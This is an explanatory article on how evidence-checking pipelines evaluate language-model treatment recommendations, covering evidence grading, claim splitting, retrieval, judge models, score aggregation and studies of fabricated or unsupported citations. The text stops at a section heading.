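# Checking language-model treatment recommendations against retrieved evidence: what it can and cannot confirm

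## What does it mean to check a treatment recommendation against evidence?

A treatment recommendation is advice about what to do for a patient, such as starting or stopping a drug, changing a dose, operating, or waiting. Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now give such advice to doctors and patients, often with references. Checking a recommendation against evidence means breaking it into statements that someone can look up, searching the medical literature for relevant passages, and judging whether those passages support the statements. A doctor or medical librarian can do this by hand, but models produce far more advice than people can read, so evaluators often use a second language model to do the checking.

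The best figures on how much advice clinicians ask for come from Vishal Patel and colleagues' October 2026 *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence, a service that answers health professionals' questions and cites medical sources. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 952,008 US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, sent it about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the same period.

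Most of those physicians were not asking what was wrong with the patient. Patel's team had a language model sort questions by purpose, as Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes. The Austrian news report Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) gives the result for physicians, from 38.8 million sorted questions: 33.1% concerned treatment and management, 14.1% drug information and 13.9% diagnosis. Physicians sent 172.1 million questions in all, so if the sorted ones are typical, something like 57 million were about treatment. (Some of the drug questions presumably belong there too.)

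Most published evaluations of these tools cover diagnosis and licensing-exam questions, so their reliability in choosing a treatment or a dose is largely unknown, according to Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026). Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the physician's own field, where a wrong answer is hardest to spot. Patel and colleagues, three of whom work for OpenEvidence, did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. The *JAMA* editorial published with the study says of the popularity figures that "engagement is not evidence of patient benefit" (quoted in Common Sense Family Doctor, *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?*, 2026).

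### How medicine grades evidence

Evidence for a treatment varies widely in strength. Mechanistic and laboratory studies are at the weak end. They might show that a drug blocks an enzyme in a dish or shrinks tumours in mice, which suggests that it could help people but doesn't measure whether it does. A case report describes what happened to one patient, or a handful, after treatment, but it can't show what would have happened without the treatment.

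Observational studies add a comparison. Researchers follow people who got a treatment and people who did not, and count outcomes in both groups. But somebody chose who got the treatment. If doctors gave it to their fitter patients, those patients would have done better even without it, and statistical adjustment rarely removes the whole difference. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so with enough patients the groups start out much alike.

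It's a little misleading to rank systematic reviews and guidelines at the top of the same hierarchy as individual studies, as people often do. In a systematic review, researchers use a stated method to search for every study on a question, appraise what they find and often pool the results, but a careful review of poor studies still leaves poor evidence. A guideline is advice that a panel writes after reading the evidence.

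Guideline panels commonly rate evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* describes it as the standard in guideline development. Raters judge the certainty of evidence, meaning how confident one can be in an estimated treatment effect. They rate each outcome separately, so one drug may have high-certainty evidence on strokes and low-certainty evidence on quality of life. According to *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), randomised trials start at high certainty and observational studies at low, and case series without a comparison group almost always drop to very low.

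From there the rating can move. Raters lower it for

- risk of bias in how researchers ran the studies,
- results that disagree without explanation,
- imprecise estimates,
- indirectness, meaning that the people or treatments studied differ from the ones in question,
- signs that researchers or sponsors left unfavourable results unpublished.

They can raise it when rigorous observational studies find a large effect, or an effect that grows with the dose.

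The rating depends on more than study type, as evidence about harms shows. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of a study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy. Researchers counted hospital admissions within 30 days and found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 people and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. The study hardly needed a comparison group, and had none, because these events are rare in any given month among people who have not had the procedure. A checker that ranked sources by design alone would wrongly mark this study down.

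*Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a review of treatments for jaw disorders, defines the four levels of certainty. With high certainty, the reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. With moderate certainty, it is probably close but could differ substantially. With low certainty, it may well differ substantially, and with very low certainty, it probably does. Each level also has its own wording. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of cannabis medicines, lists the wording from high to very low certainty: a treatment "reduces" a risk, "probably reduces" it, "may reduce" it, or has effects that are "very uncertain". If a model changes "may reduce" to "reduces", its recommendation overstates the certainty of the evidence.

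GRADE users rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence behind it. Recommendations are strong or conditional (some panels say "weak"). Guyatt's *Core GRADE 7* (2025) explains that panels generally make a strong recommendation only when certainty is high or moderate. Even with high certainty, a panel may make only a conditional recommendation, for example when trials show that a drug has a small benefit and an unpleasant side effect. Common Sense Family Doctor reports that OpenEvidence now attaches a letter to its answers, from A (strong) to D (minimal). The letter is a rating of the evidence, so an A does not by itself mean that most patients should have the treatment.

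This grading needs a definite question. The usual form is PICO, which stands for patient (or population), intervention, comparison and outcome. Guyatt's *Core GRADE 1* (2025) treats this as the first step. Suppose a 74-year-old woman has severe kidney disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. "Should she have a blood thinner?" is too vague to look up. In PICO form, the question becomes "In older adults with atrial fibrillation and severe kidney disease (P), does a full-dose anticoagulant (I), compared with no anticoagulant (C), prevent strokes (O)?" Changing any part of the question changes which studies are relevant. If the outcome is major bleeding, for example, the same drug may look much worse.

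### Writing with sources and checking afterwards

OpenEvidence uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), according to the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. In RAG, the system first retrieves passages that may be relevant to the question from a document collection or the web. The model then writes its answer with those passages in its input.

A checking pipeline takes a finished answer and splits it into claims, each a single checkable statement. It searches for evidence on each claim, then passes the claim and the evidence to a judge model, the language model that decides whether the evidence supports the claim. For the woman above, the recommendation might be "start an anticoagulant at full dose". The underlying claims might be that anticoagulants prevent strokes in atrial fibrillation and that kidney disease does not require a dose change.

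Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and a later evidence check are easy to confuse because both involve a search and produce a list of sources. But a RAG citation shows only what the system offered as support. The model may have overstated the passage or filled a gap from its training, and the search may have missed an important study. A later check can find evidence the model didn't have, but it can also repeat the mistake if it searches the same collection in the same way. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, caution more generally against treating agreement between AI outputs as independent confirmation, because the outputs may share sources.

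### Verdicts and error rates

The pipeline gives each claim a verdict. *Supported* means that a passage, if true, backs the claim. *Partially supported* means that it backs only part of the claim, or a weaker version. *Contradicted* means that the evidence goes against the claim. *Not found* means that the search found nothing that settles the claim either way. A pipeline may also abstain, giving no verdict, when the evidence is insufficient. Because support is a relation between a passage and a claim, a supported claim can still be false, for instance if the passage comes from a bad study, and a true claim may lack support.

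To find out how good a pipeline is, evaluators run it on claims whose truth somebody, normally a clinician, has already settled. Two numbers summarise the result. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the pipeline flags, and specificity is the share of true claims that it passes. Here are invented counts for 100 claims, where any verdict short of "supported" counts as a flag:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
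|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| True claims | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The pipeline flags 15 of the 20 false claims, a sensitivity of 75%, and passes 72 of the 80 true ones, a specificity of 90%. A doctor reading the output wants to know how far to trust a pass or a flag. Of the 77 claims that passed, 5 are false, about one in fifteen. Of the 23 flags, 8 are false alarms. Both shares depend on how common false claims are. If only 4 claims in 100 were false, the same pipeline would raise about 13 flags, and roughly three in four would be false alarms.

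Sensitivity and specificity also depend on which verdicts count as flags. Suppose the verdict was "not found" for 5 of the 15 false claims caught and 6 of the 8 true claims wrongly flagged. An evaluator who treats "not found" as a pass would report a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 97.5% from the same verdicts. Dropping abstentions from the count can similarly make a pipeline look better than it is.

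### Four questions

"Has someone checked this?" can mean at least four things:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Is it sound and current?
4. Does it apply to this patient?

Peng and Feng make nearly the same distinctions, but they combine whether a source is sound and whether it fits the user's situation into a single question. Separating the two is useful because a sound source can still be about people in a different situation.

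Go back to the woman with atrial fibrillation. A model tells her to take a full-dose anticoagulant because it prevents strokes, and cites a journal article. The article is real, and the authors, title and year all match. But its authors studied blood clots in the leg after surgery and did not count strokes. The source exists and does not support the claim. (Auditors of AI citations have found this kind of mismatch as well as outright invented references.)

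Suppose instead that a better-matched article reports fewer strokes among people who took the drug, in almost the same words as the claim. The study compared 60 people whose doctors had prescribed the drug with 60 whose doctors had thought them too frail for it, and a large randomised trial has since found a much smaller benefit. The article supports the claim, but it is neither sound nor current.

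Citing the large trial instead would provide recent, sound evidence that the full dose prevents strokes. But the trial excluded anyone with severe kidney disease, and nobody has shown that its findings apply to this woman. If the kidneys clear the drug, the dose that was safe in the trial could build up in her blood and make her bleed.

A "supported" verdict shows only that the recommendation is supported, in the sense defined above, though readers will be tempted to read more into it. Jeannot summarises the *JAMA* editorial as warning that a reference does not guarantee that the source was read correctly or applied correctly to the patient.

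A "no" can also mislead. Models sometimes invent a reference for a true statement, so a checker who rejects every statement whose cited article doesn't exist will reject some good advice. A nonexistent article means only that the citation provides no support. The checker has to search again to find out whether other evidence supports the statement.

### Values and trade-offs

Suppose the answer to all four questions is yes. In a good, recent trial of people just like this woman, researchers found 20 fewer strokes and 15 more serious bleeds for every 1,000 people treated for a year (these figures are also invented). A pipeline can check both numbers, but it can't confirm from them that she should take the drug, because that also depends on how bad a stroke is to her compared with a bleed, and on how much the cost and inconvenience matter to her. Two women who both understand the trial might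 decide differently. One who nursed her husband through a disabling stroke might accept the drug, while one who nearly died of a bleeding ulcer might refuse it.

Guideline panels deal with this openly. Guyatt advises them to start with evidence about what patients value, decide the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important, and state the values behind their advice. *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, a 2026 European guideline, based the strength of its recommendations on the balance of good and bad effects, the certainty of the evidence, values and preferences, resources, cost-effectiveness, equity, acceptability and feasibility. Researchers can study some of these factors, for example by surveying how most patients rank a stroke against a bleed, but a survey can't establish how a particular patient ranks them.

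A pipeline may still label "she should take the drug" as "supported", typically because the search found a guideline with the same advice. This means that a panel weighed the trade-offs and recommended the drug. If the recommendation was conditional, the panel expected that some patients would reasonably choose otherwise.

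## How does a checking pipeline work, step by step?

Most pipelines that check medical answers follow a pattern from *FActScore* (2023). Sewon Min and colleagues split model-written biographies into short statements, each with one piece of information, and counted how many a chosen reference source supported. SAFE (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) added web search, so the judge model no longer depended on one fixed source. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) place their pipeline in this line of work in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. Their pipeline checks answers about heart disease against four European Society of Cardiology guidelines.

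The method suits biographies better than treatment advice. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind it: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a statement, every statement matters equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. The last two are a poor fit for medicine, where a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong trial date and guidelines can conflict with one another.

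Here is an invented case to follow through the stages. An 82-year-old woman who weighs 55 kg has atrial fibrillation. Her doctor asks a chatbot what to prescribe, and the model answers: "Apixaban lowers stroke risk in atrial fibrillation. The standard dose is 5 mg twice daily. Your patient weighs 55 kg and should take that dose." (Apixaban is an anticoagulant.)

### Splitting the answer into claims

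A language model normally does the splitting. Masimov and colleagues instruct it to put one fact in each claim, and to tag the claim either as a general medical statement or as a statement about this patient. The apixaban answer should give two general claims and two about the patient:

- Apixaban lowers stroke risk in atrial fibrillation.
- The standard dose is 5 mg twice daily.
- The patient weighs 55 kg.
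- The patient should take that dose.

Real answers are usually longer. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026), the median answer contained seven claims, and most of the answers were about cancer treatment.

If the splitter skips a sentence, no later stage will check it. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) therefore numbers the sentences of the answer and requires each number to appear against at least one claim. The splitter may also correct an error without flagging it, for example by replacing a wrong dose with the right one. The judge then passes a statement that the answer never made, so *MedSNIP* instructs the splitter not to correct claims that look wrong. Splitting can also separate a conclusion from its reason. When "A because B" becomes two claims, each may be true,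 but no stage checks whether B is a reason for A.

The next step is to rewrite each claim so that it can be understood on its own. "The standard dose is 5 mg twice daily" doesn't name a drug, so it becomes "The standard dose of apixaban in atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice daily." The advice to the patient becomes "An 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation who weighs 55 kg should take apixaban 5 mg twice daily." If the rewriter leaves out her age and weight, this claim becomes one about people with atrial fibrillation in general, and any passage about the standard dose will seem to support it. The rewriter can also add medical facts that weren't in the answer.

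Rewording has limits when statements depend on each other. Iqbal and colleagues compared raw claims with versions that annotators had reworded and, where statements depended on each other, joined together. Rewording alone gave 94% of the improvement in the judge's error detection for statements that stood on their own, but only 26% for statements that belonged together.

Some pipelines leave the claim as it is and give the judge the whole question and answer as background. This risks circular reasoning, because the judge may count the answer as evidence for a claim taken from it. Iqbal and colleagues explicitly forbid this in their instructions and allow the judge to use the answer only to work out what the claim means.

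### Writing the query

The simplest query is the claim itself. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to fetch ten passages per claim. But a query that repeats a claim tends to find pages that repeat it too. Iqbal and colleagues instead have a model write the query, and ask for wording that would turn up evidence against the claim. For the standard-dose claim, that might be "apixaban dose reduction atrial fibrillation" rather than "apixaban 5 mg twice daily". They also use keywords for PubMed, the main database of biomedical abstracts, and ordinary web queries for consumer information or recent guidelines.

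The search query has to describe the patient, or it will return evidence about different kinds of patients. In *SentryLine* (2026), a question-answering system for cancer care, a model first extracts the treatment, cancer type, biomarker, population and treatment line (whether this is the patient's first treatment, second and so on) from the question. The system then uses these details to narrow the search.

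### Finding and ranking passages

Documents have to be split into passages before anyone can search them. Vladika and colleagues split guidelines into overlapping passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Masimov and colleagues built 627 records by hand and tried two sizes. The larger records each held a whole table, while the smaller ones each held a single recommendation or, for some tables, a single row. The relevant line is harder to find in a large passage, but a small passage can leave out the heading or footnote that specifies which patients the line applies to.

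Keyword ranking scores a passage by the query words it contains. In BM25, the usual formula, a rare word such as "apixaban" counts for more than a common one such as "risk", and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. BM25 works well for drug names but misses synonyms, so a search for "anticoagulant" doesn't match "blood thinner".

Embedding search can match synonyms because an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists *a* and *b* point the same way. It is calculated as (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. However, a similar text may not be relevant. For example, "apixaban 5 mg" and "apixaban 2.5 mg" may get almost identical lists even though the doses differ.

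Many systems combine keyword and embedding search. In *VerifAI*, Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026) built a search engine over about 25.5 million PubMed abstracts. It divides each score by the highest score in the same search, then adds 0.7 times the keyword result to 0.3 times the embedding result. A passage with 90% of the top keyword score and 50% of the top embedding score gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

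They tested the engine on questions for which experts had already picked out the relevant articles, using mean average precision, a measure that rises as more of those articles appear near the top. The mixture scored 42.5%, keywords alone 41.1% and embeddings alone 26.1%, while PubMed's own search managed 19.1%. So nearly all the benefit came from the keywords. That result may not hold for newer embedding models, though. Huang and colleagues found that one of these, Qwen3, brought back more usable passages than two mixtures that included BM25. (They had built the mixtures with reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and adds up a fraction for each list, usually 1 / (60 + rank).)

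A pipeline can also send the query to a live search engine. Iqbal and colleagues search Google and PubMed at the same time and take up to three passages from each. The web search brings in recent material, but its results can change from day to day, which makes a verdict hard to reproduce.

The last step before judging is reranking. The first search has to be fast because it covers the whole collection. A slower model can then read the claim together with each of the best candidates and put them in a better order. Vladika and colleagues used a similar step after the check to show readers where each claim came from. They had GPT-4o rank passages by how well they matched the claim. It put the right passage first in 75% of cases and in the top three in 91.9%, better than cosine similarity did. Reranking can't recover a passage that the first search missed, and it can push the decisive passage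 below the cut-off.

### Giving the verdict

The judge model next reads the claim and the passages. Masimov and colleagues give it five passages, tell it to use nothing else, and ask for a verdict, the label of the most relevant passage and a one-sentence reason. Huang and colleagues require it to cite or quote the text that supports its verdict. Quotations are useful because a program can check that the words occur in the passage, and a doctor can read them in seconds. But an accurate quotation does not show that the judge considered the other passages.

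Huang and colleagues used another model to classify the mistakes in the written reasoning of six judges. One common mistake was treating evidence that did not contradict a claim as if it refuted it. GPT-5.4 did this in 6.4% of its verdicts, and Gemma 3, a smaller open model, did it in 22.1%. Another was overlooking relevant passages, at rates from 3.2% for GPT-5.4 to 20.6% for Mistral Small 3.

The judge should find direct support for both general claims in the apixaban answer, so both pass. Apixaban does lower stroke risk in atrial fibrillation, and the standard dose is 5 mg twice daily.

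Pipelines differ in how they handle claims about the patient. Masimov and colleagues mark every such claim "unverifiable" without searching, because a general guideline cannot confirm someone's weight. Vladika and colleagues let the judge use the doctor's question as a source, so "the patient weighs 55 kg" is marked "true". Their judge can answer only "true" or "false", so it must also use whatever passages the search found to decide whether she should take 5 mg.

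The dose is still wrong for her, because someone as old and light as she is should take half as much. The first pipeline doesn't check for this error because it runs no search on the claim that contains it.

### Searching again when the judge is unsure

One search is often not enough. *FIRE* (2024) introduced a loop in which the model either gives a verdict or searches again, depending on how confident it is. Iqbal and colleagues use a medical version:

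1. Start with an empty evidence pool, E₀ = ∅.
2. In round *t*, have a model write a query from the claim, the original question and the passages already in the pool.
3. Search the web and PubMed and add the new passages: Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ ∪ web results ∪ PubMed results.
4. Have the judge read the claim, the question and the whole pool, and return a verdict (true, false or abstain) with a confidence cₜ between 0 and 1.
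5. If the verdict is true or false and cₜ is at least τ, the confidence threshold, accept it and stop.
6. Otherwise go back to step 2, for at most five rounds.
7. If no verdict has passed the threshold by then, abstain.

In practice, Iqbal and colleagues make the last step more lenient. They ask the judge one final time, with no more searching, and tell it to abstain rather than guess "false". It may still call a claim false if it has concrete evidence, such as a dose outside the permitted range. Their instructions for the earlier rounds are much stricter and count a specific claim as false if the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly refutes it. The same inconclusive evidence can therefore lead to "false" in round two and an abstention at the end.

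The judge estimates its own confidence. Iqbal and colleagues ask for a confidence of 0.90 or more when the evidence is direct and specific, and for another search when confidence is below 0.50, but the loop doesn't test whether a judge that reports 0.90 is right 90% of the time. On their held-out test, raising τ to 0.90 improved the score for finding false claims to 0.552, from 0.491 with no search. It also left 39% of the claims without a verdict, so part of the gain may come from dropping the harder claims.

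The loop was partly a way to save money. When FIRE's judge is highly confident, it relies on its training instead of searching, which cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average. This is risky for medical advice, and Iqbal and colleagues require a search whenever a claim contains a specific dose, range or threshold.

Extra rounds of searching don't reliably help either. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared a FIRE-style loop with a single search on two small sets of non-medical claims. The loop got 30 of 63 real-world claims right, compared with 24 for the single search, but only 31 of 55 climate claims, compared with 33. Given the correct evidence, the model got 87.3% of the real-world claims and 70.9% of the climate claims right, well above its results with either kind of search.

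With the apixaban answer, the loop would probably stop after one round. The prescribing information gives the standard dose plainly, so the judge's confidence would be high. Even if a query worded to find contrary evidence retrieved the rule for older, lighter patients, the claim would rightly pass, because 5 mg is the standard dose.

### Combining the verdicts

Someone who wants one result for the whole answer needs a rule for combining the verdicts. *FActScore* uses the share supported:

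score = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

Another common rule is that the answer fails if any claim fails. (Iqbal and colleagues call this the *FActScore* default, but the formula above is the one in the original paper.) They also tested rules under which an answer fails only if two or more claims fail, or if most of them do. These can disagree sharply, as three invented answers show:

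| Answer | Share supported | Fails if any claim fails | Fails if two or more fail | Fails if most fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, 1 failed | 95% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 5 claims, 2 failed | 60% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 1 claim, 1 failed | 0% | Fails | Passes | Fails |

An answer can have 95% of its claims pass and still be dangerous if the one failed claim out of 20 recommends a tenfold overdose. Failing the whole answer for any failed claim would catch the overdose, but it would also make long answers more likely to fail even when they are correct. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of each other. A completely correct answer with seven claims would then fail 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷), and one with 14 claims would fail 51% of the time.

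The choice of rule can change a study's conclusion. Iqbal and colleagues compared how well judges do with single facts and with small groups of related facts. Judges did clearly better with groups in 12 of 14 comparisons when two failed claims were needed to fail an answer, but in only 7 when one was enough.

A language model can also combine the verdicts on individual facts. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod, 2026) gives a final model the original claim, the source document and the lists of supported and refuted facts. Replacing that model with a majority vote lowered F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of targets the system finds, from 66.7% to 52.1%. This is strong evidence against simple voting, at least on the 300 biomedical claims in that test. But the final model can misread its input, and its decision is harder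 to audit than a vote count.

The evaluator also needs a rule for claims without a clear verdict. In Masimov and colleagues' scheme, the apixaban answer has two supported claims and two unverifiable ones. It scores 100% if the evaluator leaves out the unverifiable claims and 50% if the evaluator counts them as unsupported. In Huang and colleagues' tests, when only "refuted" counted as a flag, the pipeline found 25.6% of the sentences that clinicians had marked as wrong. It found 55.8% when "no evidence" and "ambiguous" also counted.

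None of these rules accounts for what the answer left out. *FActScore* measures precision but not recall, so a model that states fewer facts may score higher. The apixaban answer never mentioned that some patients need a lower dose, and the pipeline can't flag that omission because it checks only the claims the answer makes.

### Rewriting what failed

A pipeline that only produces a score stops there. Other pipelines send the failed claims and the judge's reasons back to a language model for correction. Masimov and colleagues then split and check the whole answer again, up to three times, stopping early once the judge no longer refutes any claims.

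That doesn't mean the answer is correct. Of the 59 distinct errors that a physician confirmed in the audit, 38 were cleanly corrected. But the corrections themselves introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors (35%) in the final answers. If the judge wrongly refutes a true claim, the rewriter has to change it, and may introduce an error or weaken the claim until it passes.

Vladika and colleagues also allow three rounds, and warn that errors can pass from one step to the next because a language model performs every step. Checking and rewriting used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer. The extra tokens would not lead to any correction of the apixaban answer if the judge examined only the two general claims, since both are true.

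### Choosing a design

If the pipeline uses a closed collection of guidelines, the evaluator controls the sources and a reader can trace every verdict to a page. However, the pipeline can't use any evidence outside that collection. Of the 606 flags that Masimov and colleagues audited, 50 were on claims that another source supported, and 37 were on claims that followed a different edition of the guideline.

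*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose training uses live search to check claims, so that the evidence stays current. To save time, the pipeline reuses stored verdicts for claims with the same meaning, which could cause serious errors if two claims differ only in the dose. Searching more text does not guarantee better evidence. When Huang and colleagues replaced a collection of 30.3 million medical passages with Google search, the share of errors found fell from 25.6% to 17.4%.

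Vinod's design starts with one document, and a small model estimates the probability that the document supports each fact. The system searches the web, mainly official medical sites, only for facts that score between 0.25 and 0.80. If the web evidence conflicts with the document, the system abstains. Limiting searches to this range reduces their number, but if the document is wrong about a fact and the score is above 0.80, the system never checks that fact against the web.

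Pipelines also differ in whether they look beyond the sources that the answer cites. Košprdić and colleagues compare each claim only with its cited abstract. Vladika and colleagues run a new search for each claim, and found that this made the check more sensitive and more precise than reusing the passages behind the original answer.

The judge can be much smaller than a large language model. Košprdić and colleagues trained a small model to sort pairs of claims and abstracts into "support", "contradict" and "no evidence". It scored an F1 of 0.88 on claims like those in its training data but no more than about 0.48 on claims about COVID-19, so a small specialised judge may not work well on claims unlike those it was trained on.

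Fixed rules are even more predictable. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) uses them to check summaries of hospital records, with tests for matching numbers, negation, the order of events and similar wording. The rules reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 on 3,786 statements. This task is easier than checking treatment recommendations, because it compares each statement with the patient's own record and doesn't require interpreting a trial.

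The two kinds of judge could work together. An expert reviewed 100 claims that Masimov and colleagues' pipeline had accepted and found five wrong, mostly because a number or the strength of a recommendation had changed slightly. For example, the pipeline accepted a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a simple program comparing numbers and recommendation verbs with the retrieved text would have caught four of the five errors.

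## Does the cited source exist, and does it say what the answer claims?

Whether a source exists is the easiest of the four things to check. Whether it supports the claim is the next easiest, because the judge model only has to compare the claim with a passage. Early chatbots often cited sources that didn't exist. For *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers with at least three references each. Two researchers then searched for all 115 references in Medline, Google Scholar and a directory of open-access journals. The model had made up 54 (47%), another 53 pointed to real articles but got some details wrong, and only 8 (7%) were entirely correct.

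The most common error was in the PMID, the number that PubMed gives each article, which was wrong 93% of the time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues could not establish why, but suspected that the model handled numbers worse than words. That seems plausible, because an article's topic helps predict its author and journal but not the digits of its PMID. Earlier studies had found human errors in 4% to 48% of the references in medical journals, but entirely invented references were the new problem.

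Those figures are from April 2023 and describe a model that wrote from memory. A system that searches first can cite the documents it finds. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, asked OpenEvidence 150 standard questions and examined all 4,979 citations in the answers. They confirmed no invented references and found attribution errors in three abstracts.

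Models that cite from memory can also give outdated references. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o could produce neatly formatted references without searching, but all of them dated from before 2018. Even if all of them had been real, a doctor relying on them would have missed years of newer trials.

### Looking things up

A program can test whether an article exists by sending its PMID or DOI (a permanent identifier for online documents) to the database that issued it, then comparing the title, authors and year on record with those in the reference. If they match, the article exists. If the number belongs to a different article, or to none, the program should search for the title before calling the reference invented, because the number may be the only thing wrong. The only judgement needed is how much spelling variation to allow. A general web search is a weaker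 test, because invented references have got into published papers, where a search engine can find them.

Web pages are a little harder to check. A program can request the address and see whether the server returns any text, but if the link is dead, the model may have invented it or somebody may have since taken the page down. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, looked for old copies of dead links in the Internet Archive. They tested five models and found copies of at most 6.5% of each model's dead links. The archive doesn't hold every page, but the models had probably invented most of those addresses.

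A program can check a quotation in much the same way, by searching the cited section for the same string of characters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, accept a quotation under any of three rules:

- It matches the source character for character.
- It matches once the program has ignored capitals, spacing, reference numbers and different styles of dash or quotation mark.
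- It contains an ellipsis, and the fragments on either side occur in the source in the same order.

The last rule is risky. Suppose a guideline contained the invented sentence "Full-dose apixaban is not recommended on dialysis, but a reduced dose is recommended in selected patients." A model could quote this as "Full-dose apixaban … is recommended in selected patients", and the quotation would pass. In practice, few quotations passed this way, making up 7.3% of all quotations from GPT-4.1 mini and no more than 2.1% of those from any other model.

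The match catches a real fault. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 31% of the 783 quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, failed all three rules, while all 1,065 from Claude Opus 5 passed.

### Real papers, misread

A tool that cites only real papers can still misreport them. Jessica Bergsbaken, Paije Wilson and three colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence medication questions and published the results in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes two of the failures. In one, OpenEvidence gave a dangerously high dose for a heart drug. In the other, it answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply.

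The researchers chose their questions, so the study shows that such errors happen but gives little evidence of how often. It is useful because they compared the summaries with the sources. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's health-science librarians, points out that earlier research had largely overlooked errors in how the tool summarises its sources. Lotan and colleagues, for example, deliberately did not audit whether sources supported the claims.

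The two failures need different checks. If the cited source gives a dose, a judge model can compare it with the dose in the answer. The miscarriage answer is harder to check, because a summary can report every number in a study correctly and still not answer the doctor's question. To catch that, the judge needs the doctor's question along with the claim and the source.

### SourceCheckup

The best-known attempt to measure support on a large scale is SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline from Stanford. Its developers described it first in the 2024 preprint and then in a journal article with more models and a different set of questions. The preprint sets out the steps:

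1. Give GPT-4 a medical web page and have it write a question that the page can answer. The pages came from the Mayo Clinic (for patients), UpToDate (for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
2. Put the question to the model under test, and ask for a short answer with a list of sources.
3. Have GPT-4 split the answer into statements.
4. Download the text of every source.
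5. Have GPT-4 compare every statement with every source. An answer with three statements and two sources needs six comparisons.

A statement counts as supported if at least one source in the answer backs it. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because some models cite after each sentence and others list their sources at the end, and it was hard to tell which source belonged to which statement. The rule is generous because irrelevant sources don't lower a model's score, and one relevant sentence anywhere on a long page is enough to support a statement.

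Doctors checked each use of GPT-4. One doctor reviewed 100 of the questions and found that all of them were relevant to the page and could be answered from it. A doctor also reviewed 330 statements that GPT-4 had extracted from 72 answers. All 330 appeared in the original answers, and GPT-4 had missed six others. Finally, three doctors separately judged whether the source supported the statement in 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the majority judgment 88% of the time, which was more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. Part of the remaining 12% therefore probably reflects pairs on which careful readers differ. The agreement figure doesn't show whether GPT-4 more often accepted bad citations or rejected good ones.

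*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, covers seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support, and some sources contradicted the answer. GPT-4o with web search was at the better end of this range, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

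The doctors' sample in the preprint had between four and five statements per answer. If GPT-4o's answers were about that long, and the roughly 30% of its statements that were unsupported were scattered at random, about four in five answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.7^4.6 ≈ 0.81). Only about half did, so the unsupported statements must have been clustered, perhaps in answers where the search had returned entirely the wrong pages.

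All seven models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The method is less dated, and it separates two faults that readers often confuse: citing a source that doesn't exist and citing one that doesn't fully support the answer. In the preprint, models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search didn't have this problem with invented links, but nearly half its answers still lacked full support.

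### Support and correctness can move in opposite directions

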